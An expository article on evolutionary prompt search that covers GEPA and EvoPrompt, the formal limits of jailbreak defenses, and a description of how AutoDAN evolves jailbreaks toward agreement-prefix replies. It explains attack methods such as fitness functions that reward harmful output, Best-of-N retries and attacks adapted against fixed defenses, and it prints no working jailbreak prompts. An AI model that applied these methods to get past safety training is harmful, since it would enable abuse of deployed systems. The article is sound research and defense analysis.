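# Evolutionary Prompt Search for Jailbreaking and for Alignment

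## How an evolutionary prompt search works

An evolutionary prompt search is an automatic procedure for finding text that makes a language model respond in a desired way. It keeps a population of candidate texts, scores each one by the model's responses to it, and creates new candidates from those that scored well. Researchers choose the scoring criterion to suit their goal. They use the procedure to raise accuracy on mathematics questions, to find inputs that defeat a model's safety training, and to find instructions that make a model safer.

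A prompt is the text that a language model receives, and in most products it comes from several sources. The operator, the company or developer that runs the product, writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before any user message and set the model's task, tone and limits. The user then adds a message, and the model often reads other material too, such as a web page or an email. An outsider who plants text in that material to redirect the model is attempting a prompt injection.

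In safety training, a company adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it refuses dangerous requests and still answers ordinary ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful response. An experiment can produce thousands of responses, so researchers mostly use a judge, a model or classifier that scores whether each response is harmful. Judges make mistakes, and a search that relies on a judge's scores will select prompts whose responses are wrongly scored as harmful as readily as prompts that actually work.

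### The loop

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defenses and describes one short algorithm that underlies both. For prompts, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with a population $P_0$ of $N$ prompts. People may write them, or a language model may.
2. Give the target model each prompt together with a set of test inputs, and turn its responses into a number. The rule that does this is the fitness function, $F$.
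3. Pick parents from the population, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Make offspring. Mutation changes one prompt; crossover combines parts of two.
5. Score the offspring, pool them with the old population, and keep $N$ survivors as $P_1$.
6. Stop if a stopping rule applies (a number of generations, a spending limit, a target score). If none does, go back to step 3.

Step 3 includes an element of chance so that weaker prompts sometimes breed, which keeps a wider variety of wording in the population. A search that always bred from its single best prompt would soon reach a local optimum, a text that no small change improves even though some quite different text would do better.

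Most optimization in machine learning uses gradients, which show how to adjust each number in a system to improve the result. Words can't be adjusted in such small steps, since there is no text a hundredth of the way from "brief" to "short". Companies that sell access to a model also rarely let customers compute gradients through it, and as Dong and colleagues note, a deployed model may expose only a label, a score or a generated response. An evolutionary search can still work because it only needs an output from the target model to score. However, every score requires model calls, so the search uses many of them.

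### A harmless example

Suppose an operator wants a chatbot to answer factual questions in one sentence. The fitness function gives an instruction one point for each of ten test questions that the chatbot answers correctly in exactly one sentence. Four people each write an instruction (A to D). In each of the next two generations, four offspring are added and the best four of the eight instructions survive. The scores are invented.

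| Prompt | Instruction | Parents | Score | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Be brief. | none | 3 | out after generation 1 |
| B | Answer in one sentence. | none | 6 | out after generation 2 |
| C | Give only the fact asked for, with no background. | none | 5 | out after generation 1 |
| D | Reply as if by text message. | none | 2 | out after generation 1 |
| E | Answer in one sentence and give only the fact asked for. | B, C | 8 | survives |
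| F | Be brief: one sentence. | A, B | 6 | out after generation 2 |
| G | Text back only the fact asked for. | C, D | 4 | out after generation 1 |
| H | Answer in one sentence, with no background and no greeting. | B, C | 7 | survives |
| I | Answer in one sentence that gives only the fact asked for, with no greeting. | E, H | 9 | survives |
| J | Be brief: one sentence, only the fact. | E, F | 7 | survives |
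| K | Answer in one sentence, with no background. | B, H | 6 | out after generation 2 |
| L | Answer in one word if you can, otherwise in one sentence. | B, E | 5 | out after generation 2 |

The first four scores add up to 16, so each time a parent is chosen, B has a 6-in-16 chance of being picked and D has a 2-in-16 chance. Prompt E is pure crossover. Prompt H joins pieces of B and C and adds a mutation, a ban on greetings that neither had. Prompt L is a mutation that failed because a one-word reply is not a sentence, and its low score removes it without anyone having to notice the flaw. The population's average score rises from 4 to 6.75 to 7.75, and the best score rises from 6 to 8 to 9. The whole search uses 120 replies from the model.

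Whether I is truly better than B is another matter. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rule of thumb for the luck in such a search. If it tries $k$ candidates on the same $n$ questions and keeps the best, then even when no candidate is any better than the starting prompt, the winner will appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

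where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's. Say two equally good prompts get different marks on a quarter of the questions, which makes $\sigma_\Delta = 0.5$. With ten questions and eight offspring the formula gives 0.32, or about three questions in ten, and three questions is the entire gain from B to I. (The formula runs high for so few candidates. The exact average for eight independent draws is a little over two questions.) The remedy is to test the winner on held-out questions that played no part in the search. The same arithmetic applies to a jailbreak that wins on a short list of harmful requests, and to a safety instruction that wins on a short list of attacks.

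### Language models take over mutation and crossover

Classical evolutionary algorithms alter the elements of a sequence independently of one another, which works for strings of numbers but garbles sentences. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a language model for both operators. GPT-3.5 received two parent prompts and instructions to combine them and then alter the result, and it returned a new prompt in readable English. The rest of the algorithm was classical. A prompt with score $s_i$ became a parent with probability $s_i/\sum_j s_j$ (the "roulette wheel" of the example above). Each generation added $N$ offspring to the $N$ existing prompts, and the top $N$ survived. The search stopped after a fixed number of iterations.

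On seven text-classification datasets with Alpaca-7b, a small open model of the time, instructions written by people averaged 71.1% accuracy and evolved ones 76.3%. A variant that compared two prompts and mutated only the parts where they differed reached 77.1%. It kept the shared wording on the theory that whatever two good prompts have in common is probably useful. On 22 harder reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5, the better variant gained 3.5 points on average. That gain should be discounted somewhat, because Guo and colleagues drew the questions that guided the search from the test set and ran GPT-3.5 with a single random seed.

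In their ablations, they swapped out one component at a time. Choosing parents at random instead of by roulette wheel lowered scores by only about 0.7 points, averaged over two tasks. Starting from the ten worst available prompts instead of the ten best lowered scores by about 1.8 points on one sentiment dataset. So with survivor selection in place, the search was fairly insensitive to how parents and starting prompts were chosen.

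The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces a line of work from EvoPrompt through Promptbreeder to GEPA. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions that tell the language model how to mutate prompts.

### GEPA: mutation by reading transcripts

In EvoPrompt, the model that writes the offspring is given the parents' wording but not where either parent failed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) argued in *GEPA* that this wastes most of the evidence, because running a language model produces a readable record, and a score alone preserves almost none of it.

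GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) starts from a single prompt and splits its training examples into a feedback set, used to revise prompts, and a comparison set, used to rank them. In each round, it picks a parent prompt from the pool of candidates and runs it on a few feedback examples, saving the transcripts: the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers, and any text the grader produced, such as a compiler's error message. A reflection model reads the prompt, transcripts and scores, diagnoses what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt. GEPA tests the revision on the same examples. If the average score improves, GEPA adds the revision to the pool and scores it on the whole comparison set; otherwise, it discards the revision after only those few runs. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the comparison set. If a pipeline has a separate prompt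 for each stage, GEPA revises them in rotation.

The other new element is the choice of parent. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. GEPA treats each comparison example as an objective of its own, with the fitness that *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) writes as

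$$s(\phi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

the expected reward $r$ of the answers $y$ that the model gives to example $x$ under prompt $\phi$. For every example GEPA finds the candidates with the top score, strikes out any that another candidate dominates, and draws a parent from the rest with odds proportional to the number of examples on which it holds or shares the top score. In the one-sentence example, prompt C left after one generation with five points. Had C been the only prompt to get question nine right, GEPA would have kept it in the draw.

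Pareto selection seems to account for much of GEPA's advantage. Agrawal and colleagues changed only the selection rule and tested the small open model Qwen3 8B on four tasks. The average gain was 12.4 points with Pareto selection, 6.1 when GEPA always bred from the best candidate, and 5.1 when it bred from the best four.

Crossover is less clearly useful. GEPA's optional version takes two lineages that improved different prompts in a pipeline and combines the better version of each prompt. This raised the average by about one point on GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered it by about two and a half on Qwen3 8B. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes another design, which tabulates how each system prompt did on each problem, lists the problems each one won, and has a language model edit the best overall prompt based on what the others did better.

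Giummarra and colleagues traced one GEPA run that optimized a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash on competition mathematics. The seed prompt was a one-line request to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box, and it scored 0.859 on the comparison set. The first revision, with instructions to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, scored 0.868. A revision of that prompt added a convention for multiple-choice answers and some reminders about particular branches of mathematics, and scored 0.919. Two further proposals failed on the few examples used to test them. Another scored 0.912 and stayed on the Pareto front, so it could still serve as a parent for new revisions. On 250 held-out problems, the winning prompt raised exact-match accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%.

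Much of that gain came from matching the answer key's format, which turned near-misses into the matches that the fitness function rewarded.

### How well GEPA performs

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two rivals. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights so as to make high-scoring answers more likely. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimizer that searches jointly over instructions and worked examples. The scores for Qwen3 8B, in percent:

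| Task | No optimization | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims against sources) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
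| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

According to the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, GEPA beats GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts (a rollout is one scored run on one example), and beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 points. The table supports the claim about GRPO except on AIME-2025, where GRPO scored six points higher. The lead over MIPROv2 exceeded 10 points only on individual tasks, and averaged 7.0 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 Mini. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, compared with GRPO's 24,000. In total, GEPA used an average of 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth as many as GRPO, mostly to rank candidate prompts.

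Evolved prompts can also work on models other than the one used in the search. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points with no further tuning, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Later tests by other groups are more mixed. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer models and found gains of 5.6 and 7.6 points on the mathematics benchmark, but none on HotpotQA, the task with GEPA's largest lead in the table above. On HotpotQA, one model's evolved prompt did no better than the seed on held-out questions, and for the other model GEPA returned the seed. They attribute this to limited headroom, since a recent model with a one-line prompt already does most of what a better prompt would tell it to do. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, tested two small models on five benchmarks each, with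 the same model solving the tasks and writing the revisions. GEPA beat the starting prompt in five of the ten comparisons and MIPROv2 in six. Both were baselines for Zhou and Cheng's own method, and a small model may be a poor critic of its own transcripts.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested what happens when new tasks arrive after the search has finished. GEPA raised a GPT-5.5 agent's pass rate on a set of hard command-line tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set that included unfamiliar tasks, the optimized agent passed 54.5% and the unoptimized agent passed 56.8%. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it was lessons about particular tasks in the first set. A second round of search, on the larger set, lengthened the prompt to 195 lines and raised the pass rate to 72.7%. Wang and colleagues work for the vendor of a competing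 optimizer, which performed better than GEPA, so the ranking calls for some caution. The overfitting is harder to dismiss because it was visible in the text of the prompt.

### Keeping more than one winner

A single score often doesn't capture everything the searcher wants. A safety instruction that makes a model refuse everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless, because refusing harmless requests, called over-refusal, is also a failure. Multi-objective selection gives each candidate a list of scores and keeps the Pareto front, and a person chooses among the trade-offs at the end. If the one-sentence example also favored shorter prompts, prompt I (score 9, fourteen words) and prompt B (score 6, four words) would both stay, because neither dominates the other. B would dominate prompt K, which also scores 6 but has seven words. GEPA uses the same dominance test, but its objectives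 are the training examples and its result is a single prompt.

Quality-diversity search instead looks for many good candidates of different kinds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it with two functions. A fitness function $f(x)$ measures how good a candidate $x$ is, and a descriptor $d(x)$ describes its kind as a point in a feature space. For each point $z$ in that space, the search looks for the $x$ that maximizes $f(x)$ subject to $d(x) = z$.

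The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the feature space into a grid of cells. It picks a candidate from the grid, makes an altered copy, scores the copy and finds the cell it belongs to. As the overview *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) explains, the algorithm stores the copy if that cell is empty, and otherwise keeps whichever of the two candidates scores higher. A mediocre candidate of a rare kind therefore survives, because it competes only with candidates in the same cell.

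*Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) applied MAP-Elites to ordinary reasoning questions. Its grid sorted prompts by features such as the number of worked examples and the number of reasoning steps requested. Over seven tasks and four small models, MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the grid with high-performing prompts in 21 of 28 runs, while random search did so in 6. The threshold for "high-performing" was low, at 55% accuracy on questions that mostly had two possible answers. Still, the grid showed that on a logical deduction task, only prompts with no worked examples reached that threshold, whichever model answered. A search for one best prompt would have found such a prompt but would not have shown that prompts with worked examples fell short.

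Dong and colleagues stress that Pareto fronts and quality-diversity archives serve different purposes. A Pareto front can consist of near-copies that trade a little of one score for a little of another, whereas the prompts in a quality-diversity archive must differ in features the designer chose. Someone probing a model's weaknesses can use the archive to see how many kinds of failure exist, which a single best attack cannot show.

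### What changes with the purpose

An attack search and a defense search use the same loop with different contents in two places.

| | Search for accuracy | Attack search | Defense search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that evolves | a task instruction | a user message, or text planted in material the model reads | a system prompt or other safety instruction |
| What fitness rewards | correct answers | unsafe responses | safe and still useful responses |

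The fitness function determines which test inputs the search needs. An attack search needs harmful requests, while a defense search needs attacks to withstand and harmless requests to answer. Parent selection, mutation, crossover, survivor selection, the stopping rule, the Pareto front and the grid of cells can stay as they are. AutoDAN, a published attack search, and Defensive Prompt Patch, a published defense search, are genetic algorithms of this type. The loop does not specify whether the attack or the defense moves first, although the order matters a great deal.

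Agrawal and colleagues inverted GEPA's reward so that it searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The instruction still had to describe the task correctly and contain everything needed to solve it. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed replies ended in an empty placeholder instead of an answer, so the instruction had confused the model about formatting without impairing its mathematics.

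## What formal arguments say about attack and defense searches

An attack search and a defense search optimize the same number in opposite directions, so one notation covers both. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be harmful requests. An attack $a$ rewrites a request as $a(x_i)$, and a defense $d$ is an instruction placed in front of it. The model responds with $M(d,a(x_i))$, and a judge $h$ gives 1 to a harmful response and 0 to any other. Then

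$$H(a,d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(M(d,a(x_i))\big)$$

is the ASR of attack $a$ against instruction $d$. Let $G(d)$ be the share of harmless requests that the model still answers well under $d$, and let $g$ be the lowest share the operator will accept. The two problems are

$$\text{attacker: } \max_{a} H(a,d) \qquad\qquad \text{defender: } \min_{d} H(a,d)\ \text{ subject to } G(d)\ge g.$$

When the opponent is fixed, the attack and defense searches are almost exactly symmetric. The defender has to satisfy the extra condition on $G$. The attacker's rewritten request must still ask for the harmful thing, but the judge can enforce that condition within $h$.

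The condition on $G$, which guards against over-refusal, is easy to leave out. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a game in which the attacker scores $+1$ and the defender $-1$ for a jailbreak, and both score 0 for any other outcome, so a defender who blocked everything would never lose a point.

An operator also faces more than one attack. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defense, defines the goal as a safe output for any jailbreak prompt, with nearly unchanged responses to benign inputs. In the notation above, that is

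$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ H(a,d)\quad\text{subject to } G(d)\ge g.$$

The maximum now sits inside the minimum, and the attacker's problem has nothing like it. (If the attacker can also pick a different attack for each request, as in the worst-case formula that Dong and colleagues give for adversarial training, the harm can only be higher.)

### Who moves last

Suppose there are two instructions and two attacks, with these invented harm rates:

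| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Instruction 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the attacker moves last, the defender commits to a row and the attacker picks the column with more harm. The defender's best choice is instruction 2, which limits harm to 0.7. If the defender moves last, the attacker commits to a column and the defender picks the row with less harm. The attacker's best choice is attack 2, which results in harm of 0.2.

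Moving last never hurts. For any table of harm rates,

$$\max_{a}\min_{d}H(a,d)\ \le\ \min_{d}\max_{a}H(a,d),$$

because for any particular pair $(a',d')$ the left side's inner minimum is at most $H(a',d')$, which is at most the right side's inner maximum. The gap can be zero, if one instruction happens to be best against everything. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026), which deals with attacked systems in general and not with language models, locates the usual mistake. Solving for the best defense against each kind of attack separately allows a different defense each time, whereas the order of play requires one defense to face them all. In the table, instruction 1 holds attack 1 to 0.1 and instruction 2 holds attack 2 to 0.2, and neither instruction does both.

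A static test measures the case in which the defender moves last, because its attacks existed before the defense and the defense's designers could take them into account. In deployment, the order is usually reversed, with an operator releasing a system and attackers then probing it. The operator can respond to a new attack by patching the system, and so move last against that attack, but the patched system is again a fixed target that attackers can probe.

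Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object to static tests on these grounds. They point out that much of the literature reuses fixed sets of prompts that worked on an earlier model when published, and they broke most of 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Their standard comes from computer security, where the attacker is assumed to know the design and have ample computing power. They say they test whether a defense can be broken, not how much work it takes. That is the right question for a claim of robustness, but an operator deciding whether a defense is worth having also needs to know how much work an attacker would need to break it.

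The operator can do better by choosing an instruction at random. Using instruction 1 with probability 5/12 and instruction 2 otherwise gives both attacks an expected harm rate of 0.45, well below 0.7. This works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret and the attacker gets only one try. If the same inputs always give the same response, an attacker who can resend attack 2 until instruction 1 comes up will eventually get a harmful response to at least 80% of the requests. That is worse for the operator than always using instruction 2.

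### One success against every input

An attack search is finished when it finds one prompt that works, and anyone can verify the result by running the prompt and reading the response. A defense search has to show that its defense handles every attack and every harmless request correctly, but it can test only a sample of them. If none of 100 attacks gets through, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. That limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the 100, and attackers don't choose their prompts that way.

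If each try at a jailbreak succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$, which rises with $N$. An instruction that stops 99.9% of tries at one request therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies Best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many random variations of a request and needs only one to work. Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so success on a whole test set doesn't follow the one-request formula. With around 10,000 tries per prompt, the experiments could resolve most of the 400 harmful prompts in the dataset, but the hardest would have needed more tries. Leaving those out makes a model look weaker than it is, so the choice of test requests can make a model look either weaker or stronger.

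*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that if a system has any adversarial prompts, it has infinitely many. If there were only finitely many, adding harmless text that the model disregards to the longest one would produce an even longer prompt that still works, which is a contradiction. This only works if the padding leaves the attack intact every time. Real models also accept only a limited length of input, so the true number is finite, but it is still far too large for anyone to block each prompt individually.

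### Counting queries

A simple budget shows what the inner maximum costs. Let each search try 200 candidates, and use 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Search | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Attack search against one fixed defense | 200 × 100 | 20,000 |
| Defense search against 100 fixed attacks | 200 × (100 + 100) | 40,000 |
| Defense search with the attacks re-evolved for every candidate | 200 × (20,000 + 100) | 4,020,000 |

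The assumptions are that every candidate is run once on every test input, each fixed attack comes paired with one harmful request, and each new attack search starts from scratch. The table leaves out the judge's calls (about one per query) and the calls that write new candidates. If the defender instead tried each of the 100 fixed attacks on all 100 harmful requests, the count in the middle row would rise to about 2 million.

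In general, an attack search with $k$ candidates and $n$ requests takes $kn$ queries. A defense search with $K$ candidates that re-evolves the attacks each time takes $K(kn+m)$, where $m$ is the number of harmless requests, so the defender needs roughly $K$ times as many queries as the attacker. The attack search in the table is also small. The figures Nasr and colleagues give for GCG, a gradient-based attack, multiply out to 256,000 queries for one short string of text. Running that attack inside a 200-candidate defense search would take over 50 million queries.

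To use fewer queries, defenders could first search against fixed attacks and then re-evolve the attacks for only the ten best instructions, which would take 240,000 queries. However, the first stage might discard the instruction they need. If attack 1 were the only fixed attack in the two-by-two example, the first stage would rank instruction 1 first and could drop instruction 2, which has the better worst case. Defenders could also use co-evolution, which scores each population against the other's current members, so neither has to restart.

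### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

A larger search budget helps the defender only if a good enough instruction exists. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, none exists against an attacker who can make the prompt as long as necessary.

They score every sentence $s$ on a behavior such as politeness, with $B(s)$ running from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good). $B_P(s^*)$ is the expected score of the model's next sentence after the prompt $s^*$. They then write the probability that the model $P$ assigns to any text as a mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

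$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

One can picture two authors, with the model unsure which of them is writing. The main theorem needs two further assumptions:

- The ill-behaved component stays bad whatever the prompt. Its expected score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$.
- The components stay distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from $P_-$, the next one favors $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

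Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the ill-behaved component is writing are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

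Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies those odds by about $e^{\beta}$, so the odds grow exponentially with the number of such sentences in the prompt. A small starting $\alpha$ therefore doesn't prevent the outcome, but it does mean that a longer prompt is needed to reach it.

From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 4.3 sentences when $\alpha$ is about one in 66 million and 6.7 sentences when it is about one in 11 trillion, so the defender gains two or three sentences by making the bad component more than 160,000 times rarer.

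A second theorem deals with defenses made of instructions. It adds upper bounds on how much the evidence per sentence can be ($\beta'$) and how much it can vary ($\sigma$), along with a condition that $P_-$ is always likelier than $P_+$ to produce a bad sentence. For an instruction $s_0$ drawn from the well-behaved component, a misaligning prompt then exists with probability $1-\delta$, and the instruction adds at most

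$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0|+\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}}+1$$

sentences to its length. In the experiment on agreeableness with Llama 2 13B Chat, the estimates were $\beta=20$, $\beta'=30$ and $\sigma^2=50$. With $\delta=0.1$, a ten-sentence instruction adds at most about 20 sentences and a twenty-sentence one about 36.

The formula gives an upper bound on the attacker's work. Showing that an aligning instruction helps the defender would require a lower bound, though Wolf and colleagues present the formula as establishing that benefit. They note in their appendix that shorter misaligning prompts may exist. In their test, the model's default aligning prompt delayed the loss of good behavior by about one sentence.

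An evolved safety instruction isn't a typical sample from $P_+$, so the second theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but much of the reasoning still applies. Any fixed instruction multiplies the odds by some factor, $P_-(s_0)/P_+(s_0)$. Unless that factor is zero, later sentences that keep favoring $P_-$ will eventually outweigh it. A defense search could find an instruction with an unusually small factor. This might matter a good deal in practice, but in the model it only makes the required attack longer.

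Sampling $n$ responses and returning the best-behaved one doesn't prevent the attack either. It raises the bound on prompt length by $(\log n)/\beta$, which is 1.4 sentences for a thousand samples at $\beta=5$. Conversation helps the defender more, because a refusal becomes part of the text the model reads and counts as evidence for $P_+$, so the attacker needs more text in total.

### Objections to applying it

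Wolf and colleagues proved much less than some readers have claimed. A commenter on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* called their result "solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking cannot be fixed".

The theorem depends mainly on the mixture assumption. Wolf and colleagues defend it by noting that training text comes from many sources, which can always be divided into a worse group and a better group. This is true, but the worse group need not be bad after every possible prompt. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and behave badly in each sentence independently with probability 0.01. Bad behavior would always be possible, but no prompt would make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the chance of $n$ bad sentences in a row is $0.01^n$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so a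 component that is always bad can't have a fixed positive share $\alpha$.

Real models do respond to prompts, so this example is extreme, but milder departures also break the assumption. A model might ignore part of its input, weigh an operator's instructions differently from a user's text, or begin a bad answer and then recover. The conclusion is not very surprising if we accept the two-author picture, because enough evidence for the bad author will lead the model to assign that author a high probability. Whether a given model works this way is an empirical question.

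The experiments test the guarantee only indirectly. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly as a stand-in for $P_-$. As the chat model read longer prompts from the stand-in, its behavior moved toward the stand-in's at about the predicted rate. The predicted threshold was three sentences. This is decent evidence for the mechanism in one model family from 2023. However, they tested only agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and the guarantee covers only the next sentence. Getting a model to write a disagreeable sentence is much easier than getting it to write correct and complete instructions for something dangerous, which also requires the model to know those instructions.

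Their estimate of $\beta$ was five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the safety-trained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer (a smaller $\alpha$) but also easier to distinguish from good behavior (a larger $\beta$). These changes have opposite effects on the required prompt length.

The theorem also concerns only a model with frozen weights. It doesn't cover other parts of a deployed system, such as a filter on the output, a limit on prompt length or a company that closes abusive accounts. The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest two possible remedies: activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, and prompting after the user's text. In the mixture picture, however, a reminder placed after the user's text would face the same problem as one placed before it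 if it added only a bounded amount of evidence, because the attacker could lengthen the text.

### Later results

Other researchers have since reached pessimistic conclusions from different starting points. *Mission Impossible* (2024) gives a statistical proof, under its own assumptions, that an adversary can still jailbreak a model after preference alignment (training on examples of preferred behavior). *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) analyzes the neighborhood of a single harmful input instead of using the global two-component picture. It defines "refusal-escape directions" as small changes to the model's input that turn a refusal into an answer while the model still interprets the request as harmful, and connects them to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. This fits the observation that short rewordings sometimes get past a refusal, which a theory of accumulating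 evidence explains less naturally.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) showed that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can exist. The cryptographic proof uses time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the harmful request inside, but a filter with much less time can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem establishes only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. The result also depends on the gap in computing time between filter and model. A safety instruction runs inside the model, so this gap doesn't limit it, though the constructed model need not obey the instruction.

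Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered wrappers, functions that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They proved that a wrapper can't have all three of the following properties if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts:

- continuity, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- utility preservation, so that safe prompts pass through unchanged;
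- completeness, so that every output is safe.

The proof uses a continuous score $f(x)$ for how unsafe the response to prompt $x$ is, where $x$ is safe if $f(x)<\tau$. Because the wrapper is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it also leaves any limit of safe prompts unchanged. In a connected space, some of those limits lie on the boundary, where $f(x)=\tau$ and the output doesn't count as safe.

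A prompt that sits exactly on the threshold is a mild failure. For the more serious failure, in which a whole region stays unsafe, the score must rise near the boundary faster than the wrapper can lower it. Because real text is discrete, Bhatt and colleagues connect it to the theorem by interpolating between data points. They also show that, for finite sets of prompts, a complete defense must give some different prompts the same rewrite. This may be only a minor limitation, since a defense could turn every harmful request into the same harmless one. They say the theorem does not cover training, output filters or discontinuous defenses such as blocklists.

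Adding a safety instruction changes every prompt, so the strict version of the trilemma doesn't cover it, but a relaxed version can. If a continuous wrapper moves the scores of safe prompts by at most $\varepsilon$, some prompt still ends up with a score of at least $\tau-\varepsilon$. An instruction that barely changes the scores of safe prompts therefore can't bring every prompt's score far below $\tau$. This limit doesn't apply to an instruction that makes safe prompts considerably safer without hurting the answers, which the condition $G(d)\ge g$ in the defender's problem permits.

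Some other kinds of defense do have formal guarantees. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that an altered attack still succeeds with some probability, and derives a bound from data on how often this happens. The guarantee is most useful against brittle strings of characters. Evolutionary searches that use a language model for mutation tend to produce readable sentences, which a few changed letters are less likely to disable.

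## One search run toward harm and toward safety

Attack and defense are easiest to compare when both use the same search procedure, because a difference in results then can't be due to one side having a better optimizer. In the best-documented case, one group built a genetic algorithm to find jailbreaks, and another group reused it the next year to find instructions that prevent them.

### A genetic algorithm for jailbreaks

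In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to automate jailbreaks that read like ordinary English. The gradient-based attack GCG produces gibberish, which a filter can catch by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They started with a jailbreak that people had written and shared online, used a language model to reword it many times, and evolved the resulting prompts. A prompt's fitness was the log-probability that the target model would begin its reply with words of agreement. An attacker can compute this without gradients but needs the target model's probabilities for each word, which are available from an open model.

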